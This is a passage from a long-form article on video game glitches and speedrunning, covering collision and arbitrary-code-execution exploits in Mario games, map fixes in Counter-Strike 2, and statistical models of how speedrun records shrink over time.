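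Most of the gaps are much smaller. If the top of a block is one unit narrower than its base, one side leans slightly inwards. When that side is at least 100 units tall, its normal is close enough to horizontal for the game to class it as a wall, and walls don't stop a ceiling from extending upwards. This leaves a strip of ceiling one unit wide uncovered along the bottom edge, and an invisible sheet one unit thick rises from it. Slightly misaligned corners leave similar gaps, and so do moving platforms, because the game rounds the positions of their corners to whole units.

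Such sheets are common. In *Super Mario 64's invisible walls explained once and for all*, a forum thread about a long video by the glitch researcher pannenkoek, a user called Macil estimates that each level has about half a dozen places where ceilings extend past a steep wall. Players seldom hit them because the game checks Mario's position only at the end of each quarter step. At a speed of 32 units per frame, Mario covers 8 units in a quarter step, so he would hit a sheet one unit thick about once in eight passes. Macil remembers bumping into nothing as a child and deciding that it was better to jump straight at the spot with more speed, which felt like superstition at the time but was correct.

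If Mario is rising when he hits an exposed strip of ceiling, the game sets his vertical speed to zero. If he is falling, it sets his horizontal speed to zero and he drops straight down. Runners use the loss of vertical speed to cut backwards long jumps short. In the 120-star run, Mario sometimes appears to do a series of these jumps against empty air, usually because he is hitting an exposed ceiling.

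The gaps would be easier to list than cases of the double push. The floor and ceiling searches use whole units, so a level has at most 16,384 × 16,384 (about 268 million) horizontal positions. A program with access to the level data could test them all for uncovered ceilings.

### Water that lifts Mario

When Mario enters water, the game sets his height to that of the surface. The designers assumed that he would fall or walk in from above, so the correction would be small. But in the code, a body of water is a rectangle on the map with a surface height and no bottom. A pond high on a mountain is therefore the top of a column of water that continues down through the rock and out below it. If Mario enters the column from the side, the game instantly moves him to the surface, however far up it is.

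Runners use this to climb Tall, Tall Mountain. To get one star there in the 120-star run, Mario falls off the mountain towards the floor that kills him. As the screen fades out, he enters the water, rises to the star and collects it. Dying as he collects it also saves time, because the game skips the scene that normally follows.

When Mario overlaps a ceiling under water, the game shifts him downwards, and speedrunners use that too.

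### Wall ejection in *Super Mario Bros.*

Two-dimensional games built from square tiles have a simpler version of the same problem. In *Super Mario Bros.*, solid objects consist of blocks 16 pixels wide. When Mario is partly inside one, the game pushes him out to the left or right, a little at a time. If he is in the air, according to TASVideos, it pushes him opposite to the direction the player is steering.

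When Mario is inside a wall, the game pushes him in the opposite direction to the one the player is holding. This works as long as the player keeps steering into the wall. If Mario enters a wall while the player is holding "right", the game pushes him left, back the way he came. But if the player switches to "left" just after Mario enters, the game pushes him right, further in. Like the wall push in *Super Mario 64*, the correction relies on an assumption about which side the character came from.

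On the ground the rule is different. The game looks at Mario's upper body and pushes him left if part of it sticks out past the left edge of the wall, and right if none of it does. Once he is deep enough, the game therefore carries him through the wall to the other side. To get small Mario that far, a player does the following:

1. Jump at the wall just below a solid ceiling, as for a wall jump.
2. Jump again at once, steering away from the wall so that the game pulls him in.
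3. Repeat this, usually three or four times in all, until he is deep enough to walk through.

Big Mario can pass through a wall with one ducking jump into the corner, because his head ends up well inside the ceiling. This is much harder without a ceiling, because Mario has to be at least 3 pixels inside the wall on the first frame of contact, which depends on his position to a sixteenth of a pixel. Players reach World -1 by walking through a wall in this way, which lets Mario enter a pipe before the game has loaded its proper destination.

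Nintendo kept the basic method in *Super Mario Bros. 3* (1988) but made it harder to exploit. According to TASVideos' *Speed & Pixel Position Mechanics*, players can still jump off walls, but Mario has to hit the wall at a speed of at least 33, about twice what the first game requires, because the sequel is better at keeping him out of walls.

### Missing surfaces in *Counter-Strike 2*

In all these cases the collision surfaces exist, but the code handles them badly or they don't meet exactly. In a large modern game, a surface may be missing altogether. In *Counter-Strike 2* (2023), a team shooter by Valve, one side tries to plant a bomb. According to October 2023 release notes kept on the Counter-Strike Wiki, players could throw the bomb out of the level at one spot on the map Anubis because a piece of scenery had no collision. Valve also fixed a place on the same map where grenades fell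 through the ground.

Other collision surfaces are present but in the wrong place. According to update notes in RTP Arena's *Counter-Strike 2 implementa melhorias no disparo e Ancient*, Valve moved the collision surfaces on another map, Ancient, closer to the visible ones so that players could stand right against the walls. The same update closed a gap in the collision at the bottom of a ramp.

This kind of error is easy to produce on purpose. *Learning to Identify Perceptual Bugs in 3D Video Games* (2022) made holes for players to fall through by switching off the collision box of a piece of terrain without changing how the terrain looked. A player or tester can find such a hole only by walking into it or throwing something at it.

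### General errors and local errors

The integer conversion, the double push and the ejection rule are errors in code that runs in every level, so anyone who finds one of them in one place can try it everywhere else. An open chimney or a missing surface is an error in one level's data, and finding one barely helps in locating the next.

Glitch hunters have found that the same error can appear in several places in a game. In *Your glitch discoveries*, a discussion on the TASVideos forum, one contributor describes looking for ways into walls in the Game Boy game *Trip World*. Someone had already got into a wall with the help of a miniboss. The contributor found that a miniboss in a different level worked too, and later found three more ways. In two of these, an enemy pushes the player sideways so fast for a single frame that the player can end up inside a wall. Another contributor fell through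 a floor in *Sonic Advance* while playing around with a pipe, and realised that runners already used the same glitch with another device elsewhere in the game.

An error that exists throughout a game may be usable only in some levels. The code behind parallel universes runs in all 15 main levels of *Super Mario 64*, but Ukikipedia lists ways of reaching parallel universes in only 11. In the other four, there is no known way to build enough speed or otherwise move Mario far enough. New methods can change this count even though the code stays the same.

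Local errors take longer to find because someone has to go to each place. They also keep appearing as designers add and change maps. In May 2026, more than two years after the repairs to Anubis, Valve closed several player-reported gaps on the map Cache and one in a wall on Ancient, according to *Counter Strike 2 received an update May 21*. Automated testers also find local errors, such as the one rock that the agent in *Inspector* (2022) could walk into.

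Some errors appear only when faulty code runs on particular data. *Super Mario 64* decides which of two overlapping floors is higher by comparing the heights of only the first corner of each triangle, and which corner comes first is arbitrary. Suppose one floor slopes from a height of 100 to 300, and another runs parallel to it 100 units lower, from 0 to 200. If the upper floor's first corner is its lowest and the lower floor's first corner is its highest, the game compares 100 with 200 and ranks the lower floor above the upper one. Mario then falls through the upper floor. The game uses this faulty rule in every level, but it does no harm where the corners happen to be in a suitable order. Ukikipedia gives an example above a house in Rainbow Ride, where a floor stopped being solid because the developers changed the order of the corners between two versions of the game, even though the floors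 kept their shape.

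## Combining small errors into a skipped game

Some errors do little until a player combines them with others. In *Super Mario 64*, a door at the bottom of the castle moat leads to the basement. The designers wanted players to win a key by beating the villain Bowser, use it to enter the basement from inside the castle, and only then drain the moat. If Mario could open the door under water, he could skip the key, the fight and the level before it. According to the notes on a 2016 tool-assisted run at TASVideos, everyone who has owned the game has tried this and failed.

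### The Moat Door Skip

Mario can open a door only while he is walking or slowing down from a walk, and he can do neither under water. But Ukikipedia's *Moat Door Skip* explains that the door still works there. If Mario could reach it without swimming, he would have one frame to open it before the water took effect. Players had known this for years from modified copies of the game, but they saw no way to get him to the door without swimming.

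In 2015 Tyler Kehne, who makes tool-assisted runs, realised that parallel universes might offer one, because they have floors but no water. The method in Ukikipedia's *1 Key* (2021) and in the notes on the 120-star run uses six separate flaws:

1. Mario enters Vanish Cap Under the Moat, a small level whose entrance is under the water. (The 120-star run re-enters it after saving and quitting.) He builds up several thousand units of backward speed outside, then jumps. At −4,000, the formula for a single jump gives 42 − 1,000 = −958, so he drops through the water in one frame. The flaw is that the formula accepts negative speeds. Alone, it just brings Mario down sooner.
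2. He makes backwards long jumps on a rising elevator until he is fast enough to reach a parallel universe. The flaw is the missing limit on backward speed. Runners had long used it for other skips, but it could not open this door, because long jumps in the castle grounds don't build enough speed.
3. The elevator starts to turn, and the game moves Mario with it, down to the floor that kills him. Geometry probably explains the size of the push. A turn of one degree moves a character 100 units from the centre by less than 2 units, but one who is 262,144 units away by about 4,600. For a character standing on the real elevator, the shift is too small to matter.
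4. Dying normally resets Mario's speed, but this level returns him to the moat, and water leaves a second number, his sliding speed, unchanged. He swims to land. On his first frame there, the player presses the crouch button, which restores the stored speed, and a camera button, which cancels the crouch. At ordinary speeds, Mario would get back only an ordinary slide.
5. He travels to a parallel universe and crosses the dry copy of the castle grounds to the place that corresponds to the door. Alone, this gains nothing, since the copy has no doors.
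6. He returns to the real map beside the door, still walking. In every frame, according to Ukikipedia's *Action*, the game deals with objects that Mario touches before it runs his current movement. It therefore opens the door before it makes him swim. In normal play this order doesn't matter, because Mario is already swimming when he gets there.

The console tends to crash at such speeds, which almost ruled the method out. Keeping the camera in a fixed position prevented one kind of crash, but another occurred when Mario hit a wall or left the floor while running through parallel universes, which made it hard to run into a door. Kehne's team could have avoided the second kind by using only every fourth universe in each direction, but that excluded 15 out of 16 possible routes. Instead, they let go of the stick on the way back to the real map, which added one frame.

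The skip was useless in a speedrun at first because Mario needed ten stars to get a cap that let him fly into the level under the moat, but a runner could drain the moat normally with eight. Players later found a spot in the castle grounds where he could build enough speed to enter without any stars. The resulting run came out in September 2016, more than a year after the skip's first demonstration. It took 4 minutes and 21.67 seconds, which Kotaku reported was 39.10 seconds faster than the previous record.

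A much slower version doesn't need the elevator. Mario walks for around 100 minutes to build up a speed of about 643,000, then moves 2 universes left, 20 right, 14 left and 4 left. The moves add up to zero, so he ends in the real map, at the door. Once he has the speed, the missing water and the order of the checks are enough to open the door. The first four flaws in the list make the trick quick enough for a speedrun.

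### A crash in the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2*

Combining errors can also give a player control of the program. A computer stores both code and data as numbers in memory, and its processor runs whatever it finds at the address it has reached. If an error sends the processor to numbers that the player controls, it runs them as code. Players call this arbitrary code execution (ACE), and they can use it to skip straight to the ending.

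On 13 March 2025, LuigiSidekick, who was not a speedrunner, posted a clip of the Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2* (1986) crashing in its last level, 8-4. According to The Gold Split's *Mario's Next ACE*, speedrunners took two weeks to notice it. On 28 March, Simplistic6502 reproduced the crash in an emulator and looked into its cause. On 1 April, alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues (2025) submitted a complete tool-assisted run, *Submission #9613*. About a month after Simplistic6502's test, Niftski used the glitch in a live run and beat their own record by more than 12 seconds.

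The crash comes from a search that doesn't stop where it should. The game has six slots for enemies and other objects, and a zero marks an empty slot. Bowser and long firebars, which are rotating chains of flame, take up two slots each. To place the second half, the code looks for a zero, and if every slot is full it carries on into whatever comes next in memory. TASVideos describes how players use this:

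1. They load a firebar when there is no slot for its second half. The code writes to an unused byte just after the slots, which has no effect.
2. They do it again. That byte is no longer zero, so the search continues into the list of enemy types, where zero stands for a green Koopa, a turtle-like enemy. The code replaces the zero with 132.
3. The game looks up the routine for enemy type 132 in a table that has no such entry. It treats unrelated data as an address and jumps to a timer three bytes before the place where it stores the buttons pressed on the two controllers.
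4. The second controller holds B and Select, a combination that the processor reads as an instruction to return, so the game keeps running. Mario then takes damage. This changes the timer, and the processor now reads both controllers' buttons as one instruction.
5. The players press the buttons for "jump to the address stored in the fireballs' positions". With two fireballs at positions 129 and 170, that address is 170 × 256 + 129 = 43,649, which is in the code that starts the ending.

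HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026) say in *Submission #10211* that level 8-4 is the only known place in this game where ACE works. The faulty search also runs in other levels, but those levels don't have the right enemies close enough together.

### The same error in *Super Mario Bros.*

The original *Super Mario Bros.* has the same faulty search, but the notes on the April 2025 run state that no level in that game allows a glitched enemy to appear. By December, 8BitPlumber, KingKappa and colleagues (2025), in *Submission #10076*, had applied the method to *All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros.*, a promotional version from 1986 with a nearly identical 8-4. The Gold Split had considered the method unlikely to spread to other Mario games.

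threecreepio, who had designed the method for the Japanese sequel, was also confident that ACE was impossible in the original but decided to check. The search began around 30 March 2025 with the version for the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese add-on that loads games from floppy disks. This version has a different World -1, the glitched level that players reach by walking through a wall. The game misreads part of its own program as a list of enemies and fills the level with Bowsers.

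From April to October, threecreepio tried every combination of enemies that the game would produce, and none worked. The level is under water, where Mario can't stomp on enemies and they don't turn around when they collide. On Christmas Day, threecreepio set up a group chat with three other players. Then threecreepio remembered that the game replaces enemies called Goombas with Buzzy Beetles once a player has finished it. A Buzzy Beetle turns towards Mario when it lands, so a player can lead it to Bowser and fill the last slot.

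This was enough to trigger the faulty search, but there was no green Koopa for it to overwrite. The second useful write instead lands on the byte that records whether Mario is standing, jumping or climbing, and sends the processor to the graphics chip's registers. The value it reads there depends on the height of a nearby Blooper, a squid-like enemy. OnehundredthCoin, who was developing an emulator, tested all 256 possible values and found about 20 that changed something that might be useful. Only one of the changes that threecreepio then checked led to usable control, and it required playing as Mario's brother Luigi.

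That value changes one byte in the code that moves power-ups. The disk version keeps its program in RAM, where a stray instruction can overwrite it. The change survives a reset. After resetting, the player starts World 3-1 and hits a block containing a mushroom. When the mushroom has fully risen, the altered code sends the processor to an address 22 bytes before the controller inputs. With the right enemies and positions, the processor gets through those bytes without crashing. Twelve frames of button presses then set the world number to 8 and start the ending.

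*Super Mario Bros just got its “holy grail” glitch* covered the tool-assisted run in early April 2026, about 40 years after the game's release. TASVideos (2024) had already published a run that used arbitrary code execution in *Super Mario Bros.*, but its author prepared the memory in *Super Mario Bros. 3* and then swapped cartridges. The 2026 run needs only the disk, though it is slower than an ordinary run that uses the game's warps. The team has made it work at least three times on a real console, but not reliably. The processor and graphics chip can line up in four ways when the console starts, and in one of them the processor reads the wrong value.

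### How many combinations there are

Anyone rating the faulty search by its effects in the original game's normal levels would have called it minor. A list of errors rated one at a time leaves out what they can do together, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the list. With n independent flaws, a player has n to try singly but n(n − 1)/2 pairs:

| Flaws | Pairs | Sets of three |
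|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 20 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

If players know 100 flaws, finding one more gives them 100 new pairs to try. The Moat Door Skip uses six flaws, and there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six from 100, not counting the different orders or places in the game in which to use them.

Most pairs of flaws do nothing together. Many can't be combined at all, because they occur in different levels or one ends the game before the other can start. Threecreepio's months of dead ends support this. So does the test of 256 values that found one way forward, although those values were settings for a single trick rather than separate flaws.

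A low success rate among pairs matters less as the list of flaws grows. With n flaws, useful pairs outnumber flaws if more than 2/(n − 1) of all pairs work, which is about 2 per cent for 100 flaws and 0.2 per cent for 1,000. Nobody has measured the real share for any of these games, so the formula gives the number of possible pairs but is little help in estimating how many exploits to expect.

Players also choose pairs by working backwards from a goal, which lets them ignore most combinations. Kehne's team knew that the door worked under water and that they needed a dry way to reach it, so they could judge each new trick by whether it helped them do that. Threecreepio knew that one more enemy next to Bowser would trigger the faulty search.

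The count is also too low in one respect, because it includes only flaws. The exploits also needed the Buzzy Beetles, the choice of Luigi and the fixed camera, which all worked as their designers intended.

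## How players search for glitches and how long finds keep coming

People find most glitches by noticing something odd. Professional testers have programs for finding glitches, such as fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of random inputs. Forward and colleagues observed in 2024 that glitch hunters did not usually use these programs. Hunters rely more on chance and on a few habits that make lucky accidents more likely.

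### Accidents and deliberate tests

An accidental glitch is of little use until someone can repeat it. One contributor to *Your glitch discoveries* fell to the bottom of the screen in *Sonic Advance* and stayed there, and more than ten years later still can't make it happen again. Another saw a strange effect in *Mario & Luigi: Superstar Saga* during a livestream, didn't understand it and dismissed it. That player saw it again while building a tool-assisted run, experimented with it, and found a trick that skips half the game.

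Finding a glitch can take years even when players know what they are looking for. Players of *The Wind Waker*, a *Zelda* game, suspected that they could get past a magical barrier. Forward and colleagues report that it took years before someone did it by accident, and more years before anyone could do it again.

Hunters can search deliberately because they know where games tend to break. The same forum contributor who found the *Superstar Saga* skip recommends making two things happen at the same time, such as dying while opening a door or pausing while picking up an item. The code for each event usually works, but the programmers may never have considered both in one frame. In *Bubble Ghost*, the player guides a bubble from room to room. If the bubble bursts just as it touches an exit, the game has already recorded where it should appear in the next room, so it puts the new bubble at that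 spot in the old room, on the far side.

A find from September 2026 has the same structure. In the opening chapter of *Metal Gear Solid 2* (2001), lasers connected to bombs block the way, and the player has to beat the first boss to get the pistol that disables them. According to GamesRadar+'s *Metal Gear Solid 2's first-ever boss skip has been discovered*, a runner called apel drags an unconscious guard to the lasers, and the guard sets off the bombs when he wakes up. The explosion ends the game, and a flag in memory records that the bombs have gone off. Choosing "continue" normally restores the flag's earlier value. But if the player rolls into a checkpoint as the bombs explode, the game saves the new value, and the bombs no longer work after the player continues. Players had gone 25 years without finding a way to skip any boss in the game.

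Some effects are too small to see on the screen, so hunters display the contents of chosen memory addresses while they play. *Trip World* reduces a flying character's speed on every sixteenth frame. A contributor watching the speed noticed that it changed differently after pauses of different lengths, and worked out that pausing on those frames prevents the loss.

Glitch hunters learn what to look for from tricks in related games. Around 2015, players of *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* found a glitch that cut runs from about 50 minutes to 8 by disrupting the game's script, the list of instructions that controls the missions. The player who found a similar skip in the next game recalls, in a 2019 post that Decicus copied as *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, that some people had already wondered about one when the *Vice City* glitch appeared. The skip let players jump to the final mission, and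 PC Gamer's *New GTA: San Andreas speedrun trick* reported that the record fell from nearly four hours to 26 minutes. It worked only in the Windows Store version. Although the idea came from *Vice City*, the skip relied on a different error and needed its own method.

Others read the code. One forum contributor disassembled *Dragon Warrior III* to work out why a known glitch happened. Bounties can also draw people into the search. Digital Trends reported that *Super Mario 64* runners offered $1,000 in 2015 to anyone who could reproduce a glitch that carried Mario past a ceiling. This is probably the glitch that people now blame on a cosmic ray. If a cosmic ray did cause it, no sequence of inputs could have reproduced it. Runners had also tried for years to get a star in Rainbow Ride without the slow flying carpet, and Push to Talk's *Meet the Fastest Gamer Alive* describes how they finally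 found a way. Bailey's *Super Mario 64 speedrunner sets the "most cringe world record of all time"* reports that the first player to set a record with this method claimed a later bounty of $500.

### Inputs that designers did not count

Players have found several inputs besides the buttons and stick that designers have in mind. Most of them work by changing how long a frame lasts.

Many engines multiply a character's speed by the time since the last frame, so a slow frame produces a long step. Suppose a character 30 pixels tall is falling at 600 pixels a second towards a floor 20 pixels thick. At 60 frames a second, the character moves 10 pixels per frame and must touch the floor. At 10 frames a second, it moves 60 pixels per frame and can be entirely above the floor in one frame and entirely below it in the next. *On Wall Clips, the Physics Engine, Frame Rate, and the Portal Mappack*, a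 post on Speedrun.com, describes this problem in *Mari0*, a fan-made game. Its programmer knew about the problem and capped the time counted for each step at about a sixtieth of a second, so on a slow computer the whole game slows down instead of Mario dropping through the ground.

In games without such a limit, players can benefit from making the console lag. *The dirty secret that makes speedrunning on 'SpongeBob' a lot faster* (Kasana, 2021) describes how a runner of *SpongeBob SquarePants: Battle for Bikini Bottom* smudged the game disc in carefully chosen places. The laser loses focus on the smudge, the Xbox has to wait for data, and the player pauses repeatedly during the lag to clip through obstacles. The runner advised against the method because results vary with the hardware and a careless player can ruin the disc or the console.

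Players of one game on Dolphin, an emulator for Nintendo's GameCube and Wii, needed lag to clip through floors, but newer graphics cards were too fast to cause it. The moderators of one category therefore let players slow down the emulated processor.

On a PC, runners can also use the settings menu to trigger glitches. Some glitches in *The Talos Principle* work only at a low frame rate, so runners change the frame rate cap during a run, as they do in *Resident Evil 7*. A contributor to *Limit on framerate for PC games*, another TASVideos discussion, names four more games in which runners set or change the frame rate to save time, and says people find these tricks by testing or by chance.

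Very short frames can also help. YaLTeR, who makes tool-assisted runs of *Half-Life*, explains in the same discussion that the game rounds the length of each movement frame down to a whole millisecond. Above 1,000 frames a second, the length becomes zero, so the player doesn't move or lose speed to friction, but the game still carries out commands such as crouching. The game also keeps a running total of the discarded fractions and adds a millisecond whenever they amount to one. YaLTeR runs these frames at ten billion a second so that the fractions add up to less than a millisecond over the whole run. Live runners can't use this because the version they prefer is capped at 100 frames a second.

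Sometimes a player changes the frame rate without meaning to. Kotaku reported on a runner of *Blameless* whose monitor refreshed 144 times a second. The game matched its frame rate to the monitor and so loaded faster, which gave the runner a record ten seconds ahead of second place in a category that forbids glitches. In the adventure game *TUNIC*, according to *How TUNIC is Affected by Framerate*, a piece of ground blocks the way to one ladder at higher frame rates, but a player can walk through it at 60 frames per second, so a tester who plays at only one frame rate would miss the difference.

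### What players have listed in four Mario games

Forward and colleagues took their 237 glitches from the Super Mario Wiki, a fan-maintained site. They sorted them using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of programming mistakes that cause software faults. One author classified the glitches in the three two-dimensional games, and another classified those in *Super Mario 64*. A third merged the two sets of labels, and the group discussed them until everyone agreed. They reproduced all but three of the glitches in the two-dimensional games, but found *Super Mario 64* too hard and relied on other people's videos for that game.

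They ended up with 32 kinds of weakness, seven of which the catalogue lacked, in six broader groups:

| Kind of weakness | *Super Mario Bros.* | *Super Mario Bros. 3* | *Super Mario World* | *Super Mario 64* | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and leftover state | 9 | 22 | 14 | 62 | 107 |
| Unusual situations handled badly | 4 | 11 | 6 | 25 | 46 |
| Unchecked inputs and numbers | 16 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 42 |
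| Poor program logic | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 21 |
| Badly specified boundaries | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Unchecked result of a function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

Timing and leftover state account for 45 per cent of the list. The most common weakness, with 32 cases, is incomplete cleanup, where the game fails to reset something it no longer needs. If a hammer kills Mario while he is climbing a vine in level 5-2 of *Super Mario Bros.*, he restarts the level still climbing, even though there is no vine.

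Another 17 cases, all in *Super Mario 64*, occur because the game checks a condition and acts on it too late. When Mario carries a rabbit called MIPS, the game checks that he is inside the level. When he puts the rabbit down, the game moves him back a few units without checking again, so a player can push Mario through a door by putting the rabbit down with Mario's back to it. In another case, the game starts a race against a turtle when Mario comes near, but starts the clock only when he next touches the ground, so a player who flies from cannon to cannon to the finish wins in zero seconds.

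The kinds of glitches changed as the games grew. Unchecked inputs and numbers caused half of the listed glitches in *Super Mario Bros.* and 5 per cent of those in *Super Mario 64*, while the share from timing and state rose from 28 to 54 per cent. Forward and colleagues suggest that experience and better programming tools removed the simple mistakes, and that bigger programs have more states that can interfere with one another. This is plausible, but four games from one company aren't enough to separate the two causes.

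### How records shrink

A list like this can't show whether finds are becoming less frequent because it has no dates, but world records are dated. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) took the 100 most popular games on Speedrun.com and kept every category with at least 50 world records by October 2022, which left 25 categories with 1,731 records in total. They studied how the size of an improvement depends on the number of earlier records.

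Let Rₜ be the time of the t-th record in a category. Their model is

log log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁) = α + β log t + ε

The inner logarithm, log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁), is close to the fraction by which the record falls when that fraction is small. Removing the outer logarithm gives log(Rₜ / Rₜ₊₁) = A·tᵝ·e^ε, where A = e^α and ε is random noise. The typical improvement therefore follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to a fixed power of the record number. Each category has its own α and β, but the model assumes that they vary around common averages, so estimates for a category with few records can draw on data from the others.

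Fits to the first 50 records of each category give average values of α = −2.484 and β = −0.934. With these values, the typical first improvement is 8 per cent, the tenth 1 per cent and the fiftieth 0.2 per cent. If the record stood at one hour each time, these improvements would cut it by nearly five minutes, 35 seconds and 8 seconds.

The noise is large, with a standard deviation of about 1 on the logarithmic scale, so 95 per cent of improvements should lie between roughly a seventh of the typical size and seven times that size. For the fiftieth improvement on a one-hour record, that range is one second to almost a minute. About 2 per cent of the model's predictions were off by a factor of seven or more, close to the share expected from the noise term.

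Erdil and Sevilla tested the model's forecasts by fitting it to only the first ten records of each category and predicting the sizes of the 1,481 improvements that followed. Its average error was 0.59 per cent, compared with 0.77 per cent for always predicting no improvement. The gain was much smaller on a measure that gives more weight to large misses, 3.20 per cent compared with 3.33, because a few huge improvements dominated the total and no model predicted them. A version that also predicted when records would fall had an error of 3.17 per cent over eight weeks, compared with 3.99 for predicting no change.

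The value of β determines whether the records approach a floor. If β is below −1, the improvements shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the record levels off above zero. If β is −1 or higher, the formula lets the record fall towards zero, which is impossible in a real game. The fit to 50 records has a 95 per cent interval of −1.011 to −0.858, which includes values on both sides of −1, so it doesn't establish whether there is a floor. But the fit to the first ten records alone gave β = −1.297. With that value and no noise, the formula puts the floor at about 64 per cent of the first record, a limit that the next forty records do not support.

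The gaps between records in the data stay roughly constant or lengthen slowly, so players must be getting better at searching, or more of them must be trying. If players drew times at random from a fixed distribution, each record would take about e ≈ 2.7 times as many attempts as the last, and fifty records would take around e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, attempts. One economic theory explains steady progress by letting people combine earlier discoveries, since each new discovery doubles the number of combinations. Glitches combine in a similar way, but Erdil and Sevilla reject the theory as an explanation because it can fit any series of records if the search rate and distribution can be chosen freely.

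These results concern finishing times. The model doesn't distinguish a record broken with a newly found glitch from one broken by playing a known route better.

### Two frames from the limit

Much of the improvement in a record can come from better play, as in *Super Mario Bros.* On 31 October 2026, Niftski finished the game in 4:54.299. The best tool-assisted run under the same rules takes 4:54.265. A tool-assisted run from 2011 takes 4:54.032, but it presses left and right at the same time, which an original controller physically prevents and the rules for live runs forbid.

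| Date | Record | Seconds above 4:54.265 | New in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | 5:00.355 | 6.090 | Wall jump; pipes that lead to the wrong place |
| June 2014 | 4:57.693 | 3.428 | Skipping an end-of-level walk by bouncing off a bullet |
| October 2016 | 4:57.194 | 2.929 | Skipping the lowering of the flag |
| September 2018 | 4:55.913 | 1.648 | Clipping into a pipe in level 1-2 |
| April 2021 | 4:54.948 | 0.683 | The flag skip in level 8-1 |
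| September 2023 | 4:54.631 | 0.366 | A faster route to the wrong pipe exit in 4-2 |
| December 2025 | 4:54.415 | 0.150 | |
| August 2026 | 4:54.332 | 0.067 | |
| October 2026 | 4:54.299 | 0.034 | |

In Super Mario Bros., the game moves on from most levels only at fixed moments 21 frames apart. Saving a few frames in a level therefore usually gains nothing, but saving enough to reach the previous moment gains 0.35 seconds. By September 2023, Niftski had matched the tool-assisted run in every level except the last, where this restriction doesn't apply. The eight records since then came from playing that level a few frames faster.

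Several gains in the table came from players learning to use tricks in live runs that were already known to be possible. Tool-assisted runs had used the flag skip before 2016, but people thought nobody could do it by hand. HappyLee proposed the faster route through 4-2 in 2018, five years before it appeared in a record.

Motherboard's *The 33 Year Quest for the Perfect Run of Super Mario Bros* already called the quest almost over in 2018, when the record was around 4:56. Kosmic, one of the game's leading runners, estimated that he had made 30,000 to 40,000 attempts since 2011. In August 2026, TechSpot's *We're just four frames away from the perfect Super Mario Bros. speedrun* said that someone might still discover a new strategy, but that this could be wishful thinking.

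Erdil and Sevilla's average curve predicts a typical improvement of about 0.7 seconds after more than 40 records. The last improvement was 0.033 seconds, about a twentieth of that. The known route seems to have a minimum time, and the record is close to it.

### Finds after decades

Players of other old games have also found much faster methods after years of searching. In the *Super Mario 64* "A button challenge", players try to finish the game with as few presses of the jump button as possible, however long it takes. One star in a lava level used to take them about 26 hours. They pushed an enemy called a bully out of bounds, ran into it for some 20 hours to build up its speed, and used the collision to knock Mario across a few hundred parallel universes. GamesRadar+'s *The most infamous challenge in Mario speedrunning has a new strat* reported a replacement that takes 59 seconds, which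 is nearly 1,600 times faster, and needs no parallel universes. The player gets the bully stuck in a wall and bounces Mario off it into a pole, then up a series of lava waterfalls to the star. Players had already cut 14 hours from another part of the challenge after seven years, according to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario 64* news page.

In May 2024, Time Extension reported that a player had opened a door in Super Mario 64 from the outside, almost 28 years after the game's release. The door is at the bottom of a slide in the level Cool, Cool Mountain. Mario leaves through it, but the hut's collision geometry keeps him from reaching it again. Tom's Hardware's *28 years later, unopenable door in Super Mario 64's Cool, Cool Mountain* explains how the player, Alexpalix, got around this. The player lures a large penguin up to the hut, then backflips to wedge Mario between the penguin's collision surface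 and the building's. Mario keeps falling without moving down, and from there he can turn into the door. A long video by pannenkoek about the game's invisible walls prompted the attempt.

Speedrunners found a new skip in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* in January 2026. The script skip of 2019 didn't work in the original PC version, where the record stood at 2 hours and 51 minutes. GamesRadar+'s *After 21 years, GTA: San Andreas speedrunners discover a wild 31-step skip* reported a new run of 53 minutes and 46 seconds. One glitch starts a second copy of the game's main script alongside the first. A side effect lets the player's money go below zero, which breaks the limit on casino bets. The player then places three exact bets, which leave numbers in memory that the game later runs as instructions to wait 15 seconds and jump to the final mission. Much of the rest of the skip, including driving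 a motorbike into a lake eight times, makes the game run those instructions.

On Erdil and Sevilla's logarithmic scale, this improvement is about 14 times as large as the typical first improvement in a category and more than 500 times as large as the typical fiftieth. Their noise term can't reasonably account for that. They knew that some categories show sudden breaks in their trend, but they left these breaks out of the model because only a few of the 25 categories had one and none seemed to have two.

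### What it means when finds stop

A lack of new finds does not mean that no errors remain, as simple arithmetic can show. Just before the 2026 skip, *San Andreas* had apparently reached the stage at which players have found every meaningful shortcut and can only trim milliseconds, according to the technology site Notebookcheck.

If each attempt has the same chance p of revealing something new, the chance that n attempts reveal nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 40,000 attempts without a find, p is probably below 3/40,000, or about one in 13,000, since a higher value would have produced a find at least 95 per cent of the time. This limits the rate of finds, but not the number of errors. A thousand errors that each turn up once in a billion attempts would together turn up once in a million, and 40,000 attempts would miss all of them 96 per cent of the time. Real attempts at a record are even less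 informative, because the runner repeats the same route and stays close to the same states.

The calculation also holds only while people search in the same way. Players opened the door in Cool, Cool Mountain after someone explained the invisible walls, and they broke the original *San Andreas* after learning to run two copies of its script. In *Super Mario Land 2*, an expert on a glitched area where each block stands for a byte of memory insisted that nothing there would help, but one hunter kept breaking blocks and found one that ends the game. Players also found arbitrary code execution in the disk version of *Super Mario Bros.* while the game's record was slowly approaching its limit, but this didn't affect the record because the trick saves no time.

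Finishing times reflect only the errors that save time, but players' lists include others too. Contributors to the TASVideos thread mark several of their own finds as useless for speedruns, and in one entry in the Bristol data, a player with 128 lives who loses one gets a "game over". The door doesn't save time either. Litston, writing for Retro Dodo, notes that going through it takes longer than finishing the slide, and Kotaku Australia called it the least important door in the world. People recorded these errors because they were funny or strange. An error that moves a character by a thousandth of a unit is neither, so no one lists it until a player needs it.

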